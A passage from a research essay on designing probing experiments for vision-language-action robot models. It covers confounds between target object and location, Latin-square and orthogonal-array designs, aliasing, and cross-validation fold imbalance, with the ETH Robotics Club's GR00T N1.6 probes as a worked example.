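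If the probe transfers from names to places, the model encodes which object is the target in a form that doesn't depend on the instruction naming the object. This form could still be verbal, since the model might recall the word "can" when it finds a can on the left. If the probe doesn't transfer, the model may not understand place instructions. This is quite possible for a VLA trained only on object names, and the researcher should check whether the arm goes to the correct object. The model may also encode the target differently for the two types of instruction. A probe trained and tested within the place cells can help distinguish these explanations, because the wording alone doesn't predict the target object in a balanced set.

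*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* gives some reason to expect transfer, at least for models that answer questions about pictures. Some of its questions describe the relevant object by colour or shape, and others by place, such as "What shapes are above the green square?" For each type, the study computed a vector that marks an object as relevant, by subtracting an object's activation when it is irrelevant from its activation when it is relevant. Adding this vector to another object's activation changed the model's answers. Vectors from one type of question mostly worked for the others, although those from spatial questions did not carry over well to counting. The spatial questions name an object, such as the green square, as a landmark. In a robot scene, a landmark would bring back part of the confound, because the named object is never the target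 and a probe could rule it out. A phrase such as "on the left" avoids this because it names no object.

### Changing the instruction while the image stays the same

If the image stays identical and only the instruction changes, nothing in the image can explain a change in the activations. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a world-action model, with a stimulus set of 256 scenes and 515 instructions. Nearly all the scenes have two candidate objects, with one instruction for each. Ji and colleagues checked pixel by pixel that the first observation was the same for all of a scene's instructions.

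Their probe classifies each image patch as belonging to the target or to the other candidate object. Swapping the instruction swaps the correct labels. They score the probe by averaging its accuracy on target patches and its accuracy on other-object patches. A probe that doesn't use the instruction gives a patch the same label both times, so it is right under one instruction and wrong under the other, and it averages exactly 50%. A probe that uses only the instruction also scores 50%, because it has to give both objects the same label. They left out background patches because a probe that always answered "not the target" would otherwise have been right on 91.1% of patches.

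The instructions describe their targets in ten ways, including colour, material, size, object type, position on the table and distance from a landmark. Ji and colleagues used one probe for all ten and tested it only on layouts left out of its training. Averaged over 270 places in the network, the probe scored 51.5% for a model that mostly ignored instructions and 77.5% for the same model after further training on scenes where different instructions call for different actions. The probe scenes came from that further training data, so the model's familiarity with them may account for part of the rise.

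Jiang and colleagues' probes were near-perfect, far above the 51.5%, even though their models also mostly ignored changed instructions. The gap may reflect differences in the probes' tasks as well as in the models. A probe can easily recover a name from the instruction's own tokens even if the model does nothing with it, but finding the target among the image patches requires the model to have matched the words with an object.

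Ji and colleagues describe this match with a small additive model of their own. Call the objects A and B, and suppose that training has made the model favour B. A patch of A has the activation v_A, and a patch of B has v_B + P, where P is the mark of the favoured object. Whichever object the instruction asks for also gets a mark I. Take the difference between the A and B patches under each instruction:

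asked for A: v_A − v_B − P + I

asked for B: v_A − v_B − P − I

I is half the difference between these two lines. In the factorial model, it is an interaction between the object in the patch and the instruction. But P always appears with v_B, so swapping instructions cannot separate the favoured object's mark from its appearance. Separating them would require scenes in which the model favours something else.

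The parts of an instruction can also be crossed with each other. *DISC* (2026) introduces a method for generating a robot's control network from its instruction, and tests the method on a real robot with three fruits and three containers. The nine tasks pair every fruit with every container, and all the items are on the table in every task. A probe for the target fruit could not succeed on these episodes by using the container or the scene, but it could still use the fruit's name in the instruction.

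### Synonyms and objects that are not the target

Using synonyms is easier than writing place instructions. A researcher could train the probe on "pick up the can" and test it on "pick up the tin". Grootswagers and colleagues recommend the same kind of split for brain recordings. To decode whether a picture shows something animate, they put all the trials with one item, such as the car, into the test set, so that the classifier cannot rely on how that car looks. Holding out a wording similarly stops the probe from relying on one word. But "can" and "tin" mean nearly the same thing, and a language model is likely to give them similar activations before it processes any image. Transfer between them shows that the probe does not depend on spelling, which is weaker evidence than transfer from names to places.

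Researchers can also vary the form of the sentence. Abbas and colleagues wrote three sentences for each of their twelve goals, keeping the object to be moved and the requested placement fixed, so a probe for the placement could be trained on one sentence form and tested on another. Every sentence still names the object to be moved, so the set cannot separate that object from its name.

A researcher can also decode an object that the instruction doesn't mention. In the 36-cell design, the researcher could train a probe to predict which object is on the left, using only the name cells in which the target is elsewhere. If the instruction names the can, the object on the left must be the bottle or the orange, so the wording alone raises expected accuracy from 33% to 50%, which is the correct baseline. Accuracy above 50% would show that the model encodes which object is where, but not that it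 encodes which one it has to pick up.

For that purpose, one can also keep the text fixed and change only the image. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that are identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way an object faces. Probes could read presence from the middle of the vision encoder through to the last layer. Orientation had no consistent direction of its own in the activations of any of the models. If a target-location probe fails, a test like this can show whether the model's vision component encoded the location at all.

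### A coloured square on a screen

The same problems arise with agents that operate a computer. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues) studies UI-TARS 1.5, a model that receives a screenshot and outputs click coordinates. Each image shows one coloured square on a grey background, and the instruction is "Click on the … square" with the colour filled in. The square appears in each of five colours at each of the 289 positions on a 17-by-17 grid, which makes 1,445 images.

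Colour and position are fully crossed, so colour cannot help a position probe. At around layer 14, the probes located the square to within 10 pixels, which is less than the 28-pixel width of a grid patch. But the colour of the square and the colour word always go together, so a colour probe on these images could be decoding the word instead of the square's colour. There is also only one square to click on, so the position that Neo and colleagues decoded may be that of the only visible object, which the model could encode without using the instruction.

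Showing two squares per screen, one blue and one red, would fix both problems. One square would be at the top and the other at the bottom, in both arrangements. Each arrangement would be paired with four instructions: click on the blue square, the red square, the top square or the bottom square. This gives eight cells, one for each combination of target colour, target position and type of instruction. As with the robot, a colour probe would be trained on the colour instructions and tested on the position instructions. A real study would repeat the eight cells with other colours and at other places on the screen.

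The clicked position must also be distinguished from the target's position. UI-TARS hit the correct patch in only 413 of the 1,445 images and clicked exactly one patch too low in 837. If it had always clicked one patch too low, the two positions would differ by a constant, and a linear probe could convert one into the other by changing its offset. We can tell whether a probe tracks the square or the upcoming click only because the model sometimes hit and sometimes missed. The probes recovered the true position more accurately than the clicked one, for which the error was 16 to 20 pixels. This suggests that they track the square, at least in the middle layers.

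## When can a Latin square replace the full set of combinations?

The number of cells in a full factorial design grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors with three levels each give 27 cells and four give 81, and every cell needs enough episodes to train and test a probe. On a real robot, someone also has to rearrange the table. A Latin square balances three factors with k levels each, using k² cells instead of k³. It is a k-by-k grid in which each of k symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. The rows are the levels of one factor, the columns those of a second and the symbols those of a third.

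Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, describes an early example by the French agronomist Cretté de Palluel, who fattened four sheep from each of four breeds on four different diets. In each of four months he slaughtered four sheep, one of each breed and one on each diet. This took 16 sheep, where every combination of breed, diet and month would have taken 64.

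Ronald Fisher popularized the Latin square in the 1920s through his work on field trials at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. Soil fertility varies across a field, but if each of five treatments appears once in every row and every column of a 5-by-5 grid of plots, differences between rows or between columns affect all five treatments equally. In Fisher's example, which used the weights of a beet crop, removing those differences cut the error variance from about 335 to 146. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) wanted to reserve the name "Latin square" for squares drawn at random from all the possible ones.

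The design reached education and psychology around 1940. Richardson describes a 1939 study by Nisbet, a teacher in Edinburgh, who compared four ways of testing spelling. Nisbet split 100 words into four lists and 80 pupils into four groups, and paired the lists with the tests differently for each group. Each type of test covered all the words and all the pupils, but no pupil spelled the same word twice.

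Fisher and Nisbet wanted to know the average effect of a treatment. The missing cells matter more in a probing study, because it tests whether a classifier can recover one factor from activations that may also contain the other two.

### Nine cells instead of 27

Take three abstract factors, A, B and C, with levels numbered 1 to 3.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| A2 | C2 | C3 | C1 |
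| A3 | C3 | C1 | C2 |

Every pair of levels from different factors occurs exactly once, so each factor is counterbalanced against the other two, and Cramér's V is zero for each pair of factors. But any two factors together determine the third. In this table, A2 and B3 occur together only with C1, whereas in the full set of 27 combinations they occur with C1, C2 and C3.

Suppose the activations encode A and B but not C. Ideally, a probe for C would score 33%, but its score depends on how the activations combine A and B and on the kind of probe.

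### Decoding a factor that isn't there

Start with an additive code, an activation pattern that is a sum of one part per factor. Leaving out noise, the activation here is x = μ + a_i + b_j. A linear probe only weights and adds, so its score for C1 in row i and column j has the form

s(i, j) = m + u_i + v_j.

We fit this score by least squares to a target of 1 in the three C1 cells and 0 in the other six. Each row and each column contains one C1 cell, so the target averages 1/3 in every row, in every column and overall. The best additive fit to a complete table is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average, which is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The readout for C1 is therefore 1/3 in all nine cells, as are the readouts for C2 and C3. Training with cross-entropy gives the same result, with a predicted probability of 1/3 for every level in every cell.

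No other linear rule can classify all nine cells correctly either. Suppose one did, and let s₁ and s₂ be its scores for C1 and C2. The three C1 cells cover each row and each column once, so s₁ adds up to 3m + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) over them. The three C2 cells also cover each row and column once, so s₁ has the same total there. Call this total S₁. Likewise, s₂ has the same total over both sets of cells, which we call S₂. The rule has to give C1 the higher score in every C1 cell, so S₁ > S₂. It also has to give C2 the higher score in every C2 cell, so S₂ > S₁, which is a contradiction.

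Accuracy on the nine training cells can still be well above chance. The proof works for any two levels, so at most one level can be right in all three of its cells, and the rule must get at least two cells wrong. It can get the other seven right by adding the row number to the column number and answering C2 if the sum is 3 or less, C3 if it is 4, and C1 if it is 5 or more. This fails only in the top left and bottom right cells. A linear probe that can read both numbers from the activations can implement this rule and score 78% without any information about C itself. Training with cross-entropy on balanced data would not lead to this rule, but a method that directly maximises accuracy could. Noise and unequal cell sizes can also break the tie between the three levels in a way that raises training accuracy.

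A Latin square does not prevent a linear probe from inferring C from A and B if the code is conjunctive, meaning that it has parts specific to particular combinations. In the extreme case, each of the nine A–B pairs has its own activation pattern, and none of the patterns is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can then attach any label to any pattern. It learns to answer C1 for the three patterns that occur with C1, and likewise for C2 and C3. It scores 100%, including on new episodes from the same nine cells. Even a small A-by-B part added to an additive code can be enough if the noise is smaller than that part.

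A nonlinear probe can do the same with an additive code, because it can combine A and B itself. Write [A2] for a number that is 1 when A is at level 2 and 0 otherwise, and [B3] likewise. A hidden unit that computes

max(0, [A2] + [B3] − 1)

is active only when both hold. Nine such units turn the additive code into a conjunctive one, and the probe's output layer does the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between activations and a concept. In the Latin square, activations that reveal A and B have 1.58 bits of mutual information with C, which is all there is to know about a choice among three equally likely levels. In the full design they have none.

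Running all 27 cells fixes the problem for every kind of code and probe. Each A–B pair then occurs with all three levels of C, so a probe that predicts C from A and B alone is right one time in three.

The 27 cells divide into three Latin squares, and a researcher can run one, two or all three. The first is the square above. Replacing C1 with C2, C2 with C3 and C3 with C1 gives the second, and repeating the replacement gives the third.

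| Squares | Cells | Levels of C for each A–B pair | Best score from A and B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 33% |

Testing the probe on cells left out of training gives some protection even with nine cells. Suppose the left-out cell is A1–B1. If every A–B pair has an unrelated activation pattern, the probe has no information about this cell and performs at chance. If the code is additive in A and B, a linear probe performs below chance. Its least-squares scores for the missing cell are −0.5 for C1, the correct answer, and 0.75 each for C2 and C3, so its accuracy on left-out cells is 0%. But if the activations also contain an additive part for C, a linear probe can learn it from the other eight cells and apply it to the ninth.

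This test can miss an A-by-B part that follows the same pattern as the square, with one vector for all three A–B pairs that go with C1, another for C2 and another for C3. In that case, the probe passes on the left-out cells too. Only the 18 cells outside the square can show that those vectors depend on the A–B pairs and not on C.

### Aliasing

Aliasing is the statisticians' name for this problem, the inability of a reduced design to tell one factor's effect from a combination of the others. It also shows up in the averages. In the full design, averaging the activations over all cells with C1 leaves μ + c₁. In the Latin square, the A parts and B parts still cancel, and so do the A-by-C and B-by-C interactions. The A-by-B interaction does not, because C1 occurs with only three of the nine A–B pairs:

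average for C1 = μ + c₁ + ⅓[(ab)₁₁ + (ab)₂₃ + (ab)₃₂].

Any three-factor interaction remains as well, however many episodes the researcher runs in the same nine cells.

*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta, 2024) explains aliasing with a small example. Three factors, A, B and C, have two levels each, plus and minus, and the experimenter runs four of the eight cells. In these four, C is plus when A and B agree and minus when they differ. To measure the effect of C, the experimenter subtracts the two cells where C is minus from the two where it is plus. The same subtraction measures the interaction of A and B, so the result could be either effect or a mixture of the two.

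The table with the milk and the ketchup has this structure, with the layout as A, the target object as B and the target location as C. The researcher cannot run the missing cells, because the layout and the target object together determine the location. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta similarly distinguish experimenters, who choose which effects to alias, from people who study existing records, where laws and policies have already determined the aliasing.

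A location probe can therefore succeed by reading either a code for the target's location or a suitable conjunctive code for layout and target object, and its accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. This may not be a serious problem, because a model has to combine the layout with the target object to work out where the milk is. It matters more with a nonlinear probe, which can combine them itself and decode a location that the model never worked out.

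### The six layouts form two squares

The six layouts of the can, the bottle and the orange divide into two Latin squares, with each layout as a row and each place as a column.

| One square | The other square |
|---|---|
| Orange, can, bottle | Bottle, can, orange |
| Can, bottle, orange | Can, orange, bottle |
| Bottle, orange, can | Orange, bottle, can |

Using the objects' initials, one Latin square contains the layouts OCB, CBO and BOC, and the other contains BCO, COB and OBC. In each square, every object appears once in every place. This is the only way to divide the six layouts into two squares, because two layouts in the same square can't have any object in the same place, and the only way to move all three objects is to rotate the whole row.

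Either Latin square is enough to balance the target object against the target location, because each object is the target once in each location. Its three layouts, with three requests each, make nine cells, half the 18 required for all six layouts.

However, within one square, the position of any one object determines the whole layout. In the square on the left of the table, whenever the can is on the left, the bottle is in the middle and the orange is on the right. A probe for the left object could score 100% by reading the middle object. With all six layouts, each middle object appears with two different left objects, so the same shortcut scores 50%. Cramér's V between the left and middle objects falls from 1 to 0.5. It can't reach zero, because the same object can't be in both places.

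Neighbouring objects are a related confound for a target-object probe. The object immediately left of the can is always the orange in one square and always the bottle in the other. A probe could learn to recognise "the object just left of the can" without distinguishing an orange from a bottle. Using both squares balances the neighbours, and if the researcher trains the probe on one square and tests it on the other, this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

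### More than three factors

A researcher may also want to vary the wording of the instruction or the camera angle. A Graeco-Latin square fits a fourth factor into the same nine cells. It consists of two Latin squares laid on top of each other so that each symbol of one meets each symbol of the other exactly once. Two squares with this property are orthogonal. Bailey (2019), in *Latin squares*, gives an example with Roman and Greek letters, which looks like this with numbered levels:

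| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | C1, D1 | C2, D2 | C3, D3 |
| A2 | C2, D3 | C3, D1 | C1, D2 |
| A3 | C3, D2 | C1, D3 | C2, D1 |

Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, and this design uses far fewer. But it makes the aliasing worse, because a probe can now predict C from A and B, from A and D, or from B and D.

Whether the missing combinations matter depends on whether the experimenter expects an effect to come from one variable or from several together. Bailey describes a problem that the statistician L. H. C. Tippett discussed in 1934, in which one of a cotton mill's five spindles was producing defective yarn. Each spindle had four components. The plan for finding the cause swaps the components between spindles over five periods, which takes 25 runs instead of the 625 needed to test every combination. If a single component is faulty, the defects appear only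 in its five runs, and no other component is in more than one of those runs. If the defect needs two particular components together, the plan is much less useful, because each such pair occurs in only one run.

Orthogonal arrays generalise all of these designs. Each row of the array is a cell and each column is a factor. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) defines an array as having strength t if every set of t columns contains each combination of their levels equally often. A Latin square has strength two because it fully crosses every pair of its three factors, but not all three together.

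Lin and Stufken state a theorem that k mutually orthogonal s-by-s Latin squares are equivalent to an orthogonal array of strength two with s² cells and k + 2 factors. There can be at most s − 1 such squares, and this maximum is reached whenever s is a prime or a power of a prime.

| Design | Factors × levels | Strength | Cells | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin square | 3 × 3 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
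| Graeco-Latin square | 4 × 3 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| Larger array | 4 × 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| Three orthogonal squares | 5 × 4 | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Four orthogonal squares | 6 × 5 | 2 | 25 | 15,625 |

Treating the six layouts as one factor is awkward because no two 6-by-6 Latin squares are orthogonal. However, arrays can mix factors with different numbers of levels. Lin and Stufken show a 12-cell array for four two-level factors and one three-level factor, which have 48 possible combinations.

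### A rule for reduced designs

A reduced design is safe when its strength is greater than the number of non-target factors that the activations or the probe can combine. If the activations are additive and the probe is linear, each non-target factor acts alone, so strength two is enough. If the activations contain interactions between pairs of non-target factors, a linear probe needs a design of strength three. A nonlinear probe can combine all the factors the activations carry, so if they carry four non-target factors, the design needs strength five.

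This follows from what Lin and Stufken call the projection property. In an array of strength t, any t factors form a full factorial design, repeated one or more times. If C is one of those factors, every combination of the other t − 1 occurs equally often with each level of C, so no function of them can predict C. "Safe" here means that using those factors to predict C does not reduce the average squared error or cross-entropy. Accuracy on the training cells can still mislead, as the 78% rule showed.

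Nobody knows in advance how a network combines its factors. Conjunctive codes occur in brains, at least. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* (Taylor and Xu, 2022) reports one for colour and orientation in early visual areas. A high score on a Latin square is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes C.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Either an additive code for C or a conjunctive code for A and B would raise a linear probe's score, so if a probe with enough data still scores low, it has probably found neither. The two effects could also cancel, a risk that *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) notes in its own reduced design. This seems unlikely in activations with thousands of numbers, because the effects would have to cancel in nearly all of them.

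This suggests using the Latin square as a first stage, in which researchers run nine cells and train a linear probe. If the probe fails despite plenty of episodes, adding the other 18 cells is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, researchers can run the other two squares and test whether it still succeeds. The first nine cells aren't wasted, because they are a third of the full design.

Before running the model, the researcher can check a planned design for aliasing by treating each pair of other factors as a single nine-level variable and computing Cramér's V between it and C. V is 1 for one Latin square, 0.5 for two and 0 for all three. Checking the factors one at a time would give zero in every case. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar check for a study of systems that look up documents before answering. No three-factor interaction in its design correlated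 above 0.30 with any two-factor interaction.

### How AI researchers use these designs

Reduced designs are fairly common in studies of what models output. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* switches five training ingredients on or off and trains small language models with 16 of the 32 combinations. The design has strength four, so it separates single effects and pairwise interactions from each other, but not from interactions of three or more ingredients. *TCARD* (2026) tests a much smaller fraction, 21 of the 455 possible prompts that combine three of 15 components. It tests each prompt on 200 maths problems with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A design this small is reasonable for finding out which components help most on average.

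By contrast, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. The aim was to find prompts whose parts do more harm together than separately, which required measuring interactions. A nine-cell Latin square would have confounded the interaction of format and persona with the effect of urgency.

AI research mostly uses Latin squares to balance order. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) offered language models ten therapeutic frameworks and used a ten-by-ten square to vary their order in the prompt, which took ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders. It was a Williams square, in which each item also directly follows every other item equally often. With three items, this balance requires two squares. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used a Latin square for its human participants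 so that nobody saw the same problem in two tasks. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly avoided using every order, presenting each question's four answer options in 12 counterbalanced arrangements out of 24.

These studies analysed answers and scores. No published study appears to have trained probes on a model's activations using stimuli arranged in a Latin square. Taylor and Xu come closest, since they decoded colour and form from brain activity, but they used Latin squares only to order the blocks of trials. Their stimuli included all four combinations of two colours and two forms.

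## Why did object decoding appear to fail until all six layouts were used?

The ETH Robotics Club (ETHRC) first probed the VLA GR00T N1.6 using only left/right layouts, and decoding of the target object appeared to fail. When the club used all six layouts of a bottle, a can of Coke and an orange, a linear probe identified the target almost perfectly. The club concluded that the missing layouts had caused the failure and that the activations did contain information about which object was the target.

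The missing layouts probably explain only part of the failure. Two mirrored layouts are enough to separate object from location if the researcher splits the episodes well, but a bad split can make a probe fail on a variable that the activations clearly encode.

### The study

GR00T N1.6 has two parts. System 2 is a vision-language model that takes in the camera image and the instruction, and System 1 is a network that turns System 2's output into movements. NVIDIA's announcement (2025) describes System 1 as a 32-layer diffusion transformer, which refines random numbers into a short sequence of actions. ETHRC used a version fine-tuned on Google's recordings of a real robot and ran it in a simulator.

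The club recorded activations after System 2's last layer, where its output passes to System 1. In ETHRC's recordings of the same model on another task, each step produced 107 image and text tokens, each with 2,048 numbers. The probe received the average over the tokens, a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

The study's summary lists 18 successful sequences and 376 sampled points, but the table of episodes lists 94 successful episodes, with three to six for each of the 18 combinations of layout and target. Since 4 × 94 = 376, the "18 sequences" are most likely the 18 combinations, with four time steps sampled from each successful episode.

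ETHRC trained one linear probe for the target object and another for the target location, using the same recordings and folds. In each fold, it trained them on five layouts and tested them on the sixth. The table shows the mean accuracy over the six folds, first with all tokens averaged and then with only the image tokens or only the text tokens. Chance is about 0.33.

| Variable | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens |
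|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Target location | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.939 |

An accuracy of 0.998 means one wrong answer in 376, and 0.964 means about 14. Time steps from the same episode resemble each other, so those 14 errors could come from as few as four episodes. The difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the club's remark that the object is slightly easier to decode than the location.

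The image and text columns do not compare vision with language because, as ETHRC points out, image and text tokens have already exchanged information by this layer. The target location can be decoded from the text tokens with 0.939 accuracy, even though the prompt names only an object.

### A balanced experiment with unbalanced folds

Neuroscientists had already met a version of the left/right problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) describes a small experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4, so the order is counterbalanced. Suppose the measured brain signal is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, regardless of condition.

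Both conditions then average 15, and a t-test correctly shows no difference between them. A classifier should score 50%. But if the researcher tests it on each run in turn after training it on the other three, it scores 0%.

| Run left out | Average of A in training | Average of B in training | A in the test run | B in the test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (A first) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10 | 20 |
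| 3 or 4 (B first) | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20 | 10 |

When run 1 is left out, the training set has one run with A first and two with B first. A's average is therefore higher, and the classifier learns to label high values as A. In the test run the high value belongs to B, so both answers are wrong. The same thing happens in every fold because the full experiment is balanced, so removing any run leaves a majority of runs with the opposite order.

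In this noise-free example, the score stays at 0% no matter how many runs there are. With noisy data, adding runs moves the score closer to 50% but also narrows the range of scores expected by chance, so the difference from 50% can remain statistically significant.

Görgen and colleagues also showed the effect in real brain scans from 17 people with six runs each. A classifier could tell first trials from second trials, so order did affect the signal. They then gave the trials made-up condition labels, counterbalanced against order, and tried to decode those. When they left out one run at a time for testing, accuracy was significantly below chance. When they trained on two runs of each order and tested on the remaining two, accuracy did not differ from chance.

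One of the two remedies they discuss is to balance the training sets. In the four-run example, this means training on one run of each order, which gives a score of 50% in every experiment. The other remedy is to choose the order of each run at random. This also gives 50% on average, but any single experiment would mislead a researcher, because it scores 0% in three out of eight cases, 75% in half of them and 100% in one out of eight.

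An imbalance in the labels has a similar effect. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) examines the common practice of holding out one example at a time for testing. Holding out a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, so the classifier leans slightly towards "negative" when the right answer is "positive". The paper measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. This area should be 0.5 on random data, but logistic regression averaged 0.23. Also removing one training example with the opposite label to the test example brought the average back to about 0.5. Across 49 real datasets, the same correction raised the median area from 0.74 to 0.81.

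ETHRC weighted the training loss so that each label counted equally, which should largely prevent the problem that Austin and colleagues describe. The weighting does not prevent the problem in the four-run example, where the labels were equally common in every training set but their pairing with the trial order was unbalanced. For the robot, the pairing of objects with locations is unbalanced.

### Running the analysis on the design

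Görgen and colleagues recommend a general check: running the same analysis on the design variables. The researcher replaces the brain data with the trial number, 1 or 2, and keeps the folds and the classifier unchanged. Decoding from trial number should give 50% accuracy. In the four-run example it gives 0%, which reveals the fault. The check requires no brain data, so the researcher can do it before the experiment.

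The response times have to be checked with the same analysis as the brain data. Suppose people respond faster in first trials than in second ones, and the researcher compares response times for A and B with a t-test. The t-test shows no difference, so the experiment seems sound. But running the classifier on the response times gives 0% accuracy, the same as for the brain data.

They also recommend running the analysis on random numbers. In another of their examples, people pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times, and the researcher averaged the trials for each button before training a linear classifier. The final test was significant for 33% of 10,000 random datasets, instead of the expected 5%. An average of three trials is noisier than an average of 12, and a linear classifier can exploit that difference even if the two means are equal. With equal numbers of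 presses, the rate fell to 5.4%.

This could easily happen with robots, because episodes vary in length. In ETHRC's recordings of the robot picking up a can, successful episodes lasted from 19 to 231 steps. If a researcher averaged each episode into one vector and the robot usually took longer to reach the orange than the bottle, the orange averages would be less noisy. The six-layout study avoids this by giving the probe individual time steps.

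*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* decodes the positions of the gripper and the target object from the same recordings, using the same folds. In each scene, the study moved the arm to ten random positions and paired each with five random placements of the object. As a check on this design, it tested how well the true horizontal coordinates of one predicted those of the other, and found that they explained at most 2% of the variation. A probe for the object's position therefore could not score well just by reading the gripper's position.

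### Two mirrored layouts

ETHRC has not published the scores from its left/right data or how it split that data, so any explanation of the failure is a reconstruction. *DAgger Steering on GR00T N1.6*, a separate ETHRC experiment on redirecting the robot towards another object, used two scenes, one with the bottle on the left and the orange on the right, and one with the reverse. The six-layout study tested its probes on layouts that were missing from training. If the earlier probes used the same two scenes and were also tested on an unseen layout, they were trained on one scene and tested on the other.

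Suppose the activations encode both the target object and its location, in an additive code:

x = sαu + tβv.

Here s is +1 if the target is the bottle and −1 if it is the orange, and t is +1 if the target is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The vectors u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and α and β are the sizes of the object part and the location part.

In the training layout, the bottle is on the left and the orange is on the right. The probe is trained on only two activations, αu + βv and −αu − βv. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, makes a linear classifier's weights converge towards the direction with the widest margin. For two opposite points, that direction is along the line between them, so the probe's weights point along w = αu + βv. The table shows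 the scores for α = 1 and β = 1.2. The object probe predicts "bottle" when the score is positive and "orange" when it is negative.

| Layout | Target | Activation | Score w·x | With α = 1, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Bottle, left | αu + βv | α² + β² | 2.44 |
| Training | Orange, right | −αu − βv | −(α² + β²) | −2.44 |
| Test | Bottle, right | αu − βv | α² − β² | −0.44 |
| Test | Orange, left | −αu + βv | β² − α² | 0.44 |

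In the test layout, the object probe classifies the bottle as an orange and the orange as a bottle, so its accuracy is 0%. The location probe has the same weights, because "bottle" and "left" were the same label in training. For this probe, a positive score means "left", and it classifies both test cases correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. The object probe fails even though the activations encode both variables and the object part is only a sixth smaller than the location part.

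The sign of α² − β² determines the result. If α were 1.2 and β were 1, the object probe would score 100% and the location probe 0%. Swapping the training and test layouts wouldn't change these scores. They would still hold if u and v weren't orthogonal, because the cross terms in the product cancel.

Noise makes the failure look less extreme and may make it harder to recognise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the object probe scores about 29% in the test layout and the location probe about 71%. On new episodes from the training layout, both score 99.9%. A researcher could easily conclude from these numbers that the model encodes the target's location but not which object it is.

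The activations may also contain a layout-specific part, since the two camera images differ. In the test layout, this part adds the same constant to both scores. If the constant's magnitude is larger than 0.44, each probe gives the same answer for both targets and scores 50%.

These two scores would add up to 100% for any code, additive or not. In training, the object and location labels are identical, so the two probes are the same classifier if training gives the same result each time. In the test layout the labels are opposite, so whenever one probe is right the other is wrong, and no model could pass both tests.

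For ETHRC's probe, the α² − β² rule is only approximate. The club rescaled each of the 2,048 numbers to the same spread before training, and its training method, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Both change how much the object part counts relative to the location part.

The reconstruction works only if the location part is larger than the object part, yet in the six-layout data the object was at least as easy to decode as the location. Both can be true, because accuracy in the six-layout test depends on how large each part is relative to the noise around it. The location part could be large but variable, for example if it changes as the arm moves. Still, this finding is a reason not to treat the reconstruction as settled.

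ETHRC could test this without running the robot again. In the layouts BCO and OCB (the objects' initials from left to right), the can is in the middle and the bottle and orange swap places. The club has 23 successful episodes in these layouts with the bottle or the orange as the target. If the club trained the object probe on one of the two layouts and tested it on the other, the probe should score below 50%. The two layouts with the can on the left form another such pair, as do the two with the can on the right.

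### Better ways to split the same episodes

The two mirrored layouts contain all four combinations of object and location. If a researcher trains probes on some episodes from each combination and tests them on other episodes from the same combinations, the probes will decode both variables from the additive code. But the object probe could also succeed with a conjunctive code for layout and location, because every test scene also appeared in training.

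Leaving out one cell at a time is a stricter test. Suppose we leave out the episodes with the bottle on the right. The training set still has the orange on both sides, so the location doesn't determine the object. The training case closest to "bottle on the left" is "orange on the left", which differs from it only in the object, so the widest margin runs along u. The probe's prediction therefore doesn't depend on the location, and it classifies the missing cell correctly. If the activations encoded only the location, the probe would misclassify the missing cell as "orange", because every training example on the right is an orange.

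The table compares these splits with those for six layouts. The comparison is based on the assumptions that the code is additive, with no noise or layout component, and that the probe has the maximum margin when the classes are separable.

| Stimuli | Part left out for testing | Object probe if only location is encoded | Object probe if both are encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mirrored layouts | One layout | 0% | 0% if β > α, 100% if α > β |
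| Two mirrored layouts | Some episodes of every cell | 50% | 100% |
| Two mirrored layouts | One cell | 0% | 100% |
| Six layouts | One layout | 0% | 100% |
| Six layouts | One Latin square | 33% | 100% |

The third column is the check that Görgen and colleagues recommend, with location in place of the activations. In the first row, it would have shown ETHRC that the object probe could score 0% because of location. Running the check on the object as well would have shown the same fault in the location probe. The fourth column requires a small simulation with both variables, and only the simulation shows that object decoding can fail on the first split even when the activations encode the object.

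### What the four other layouts add

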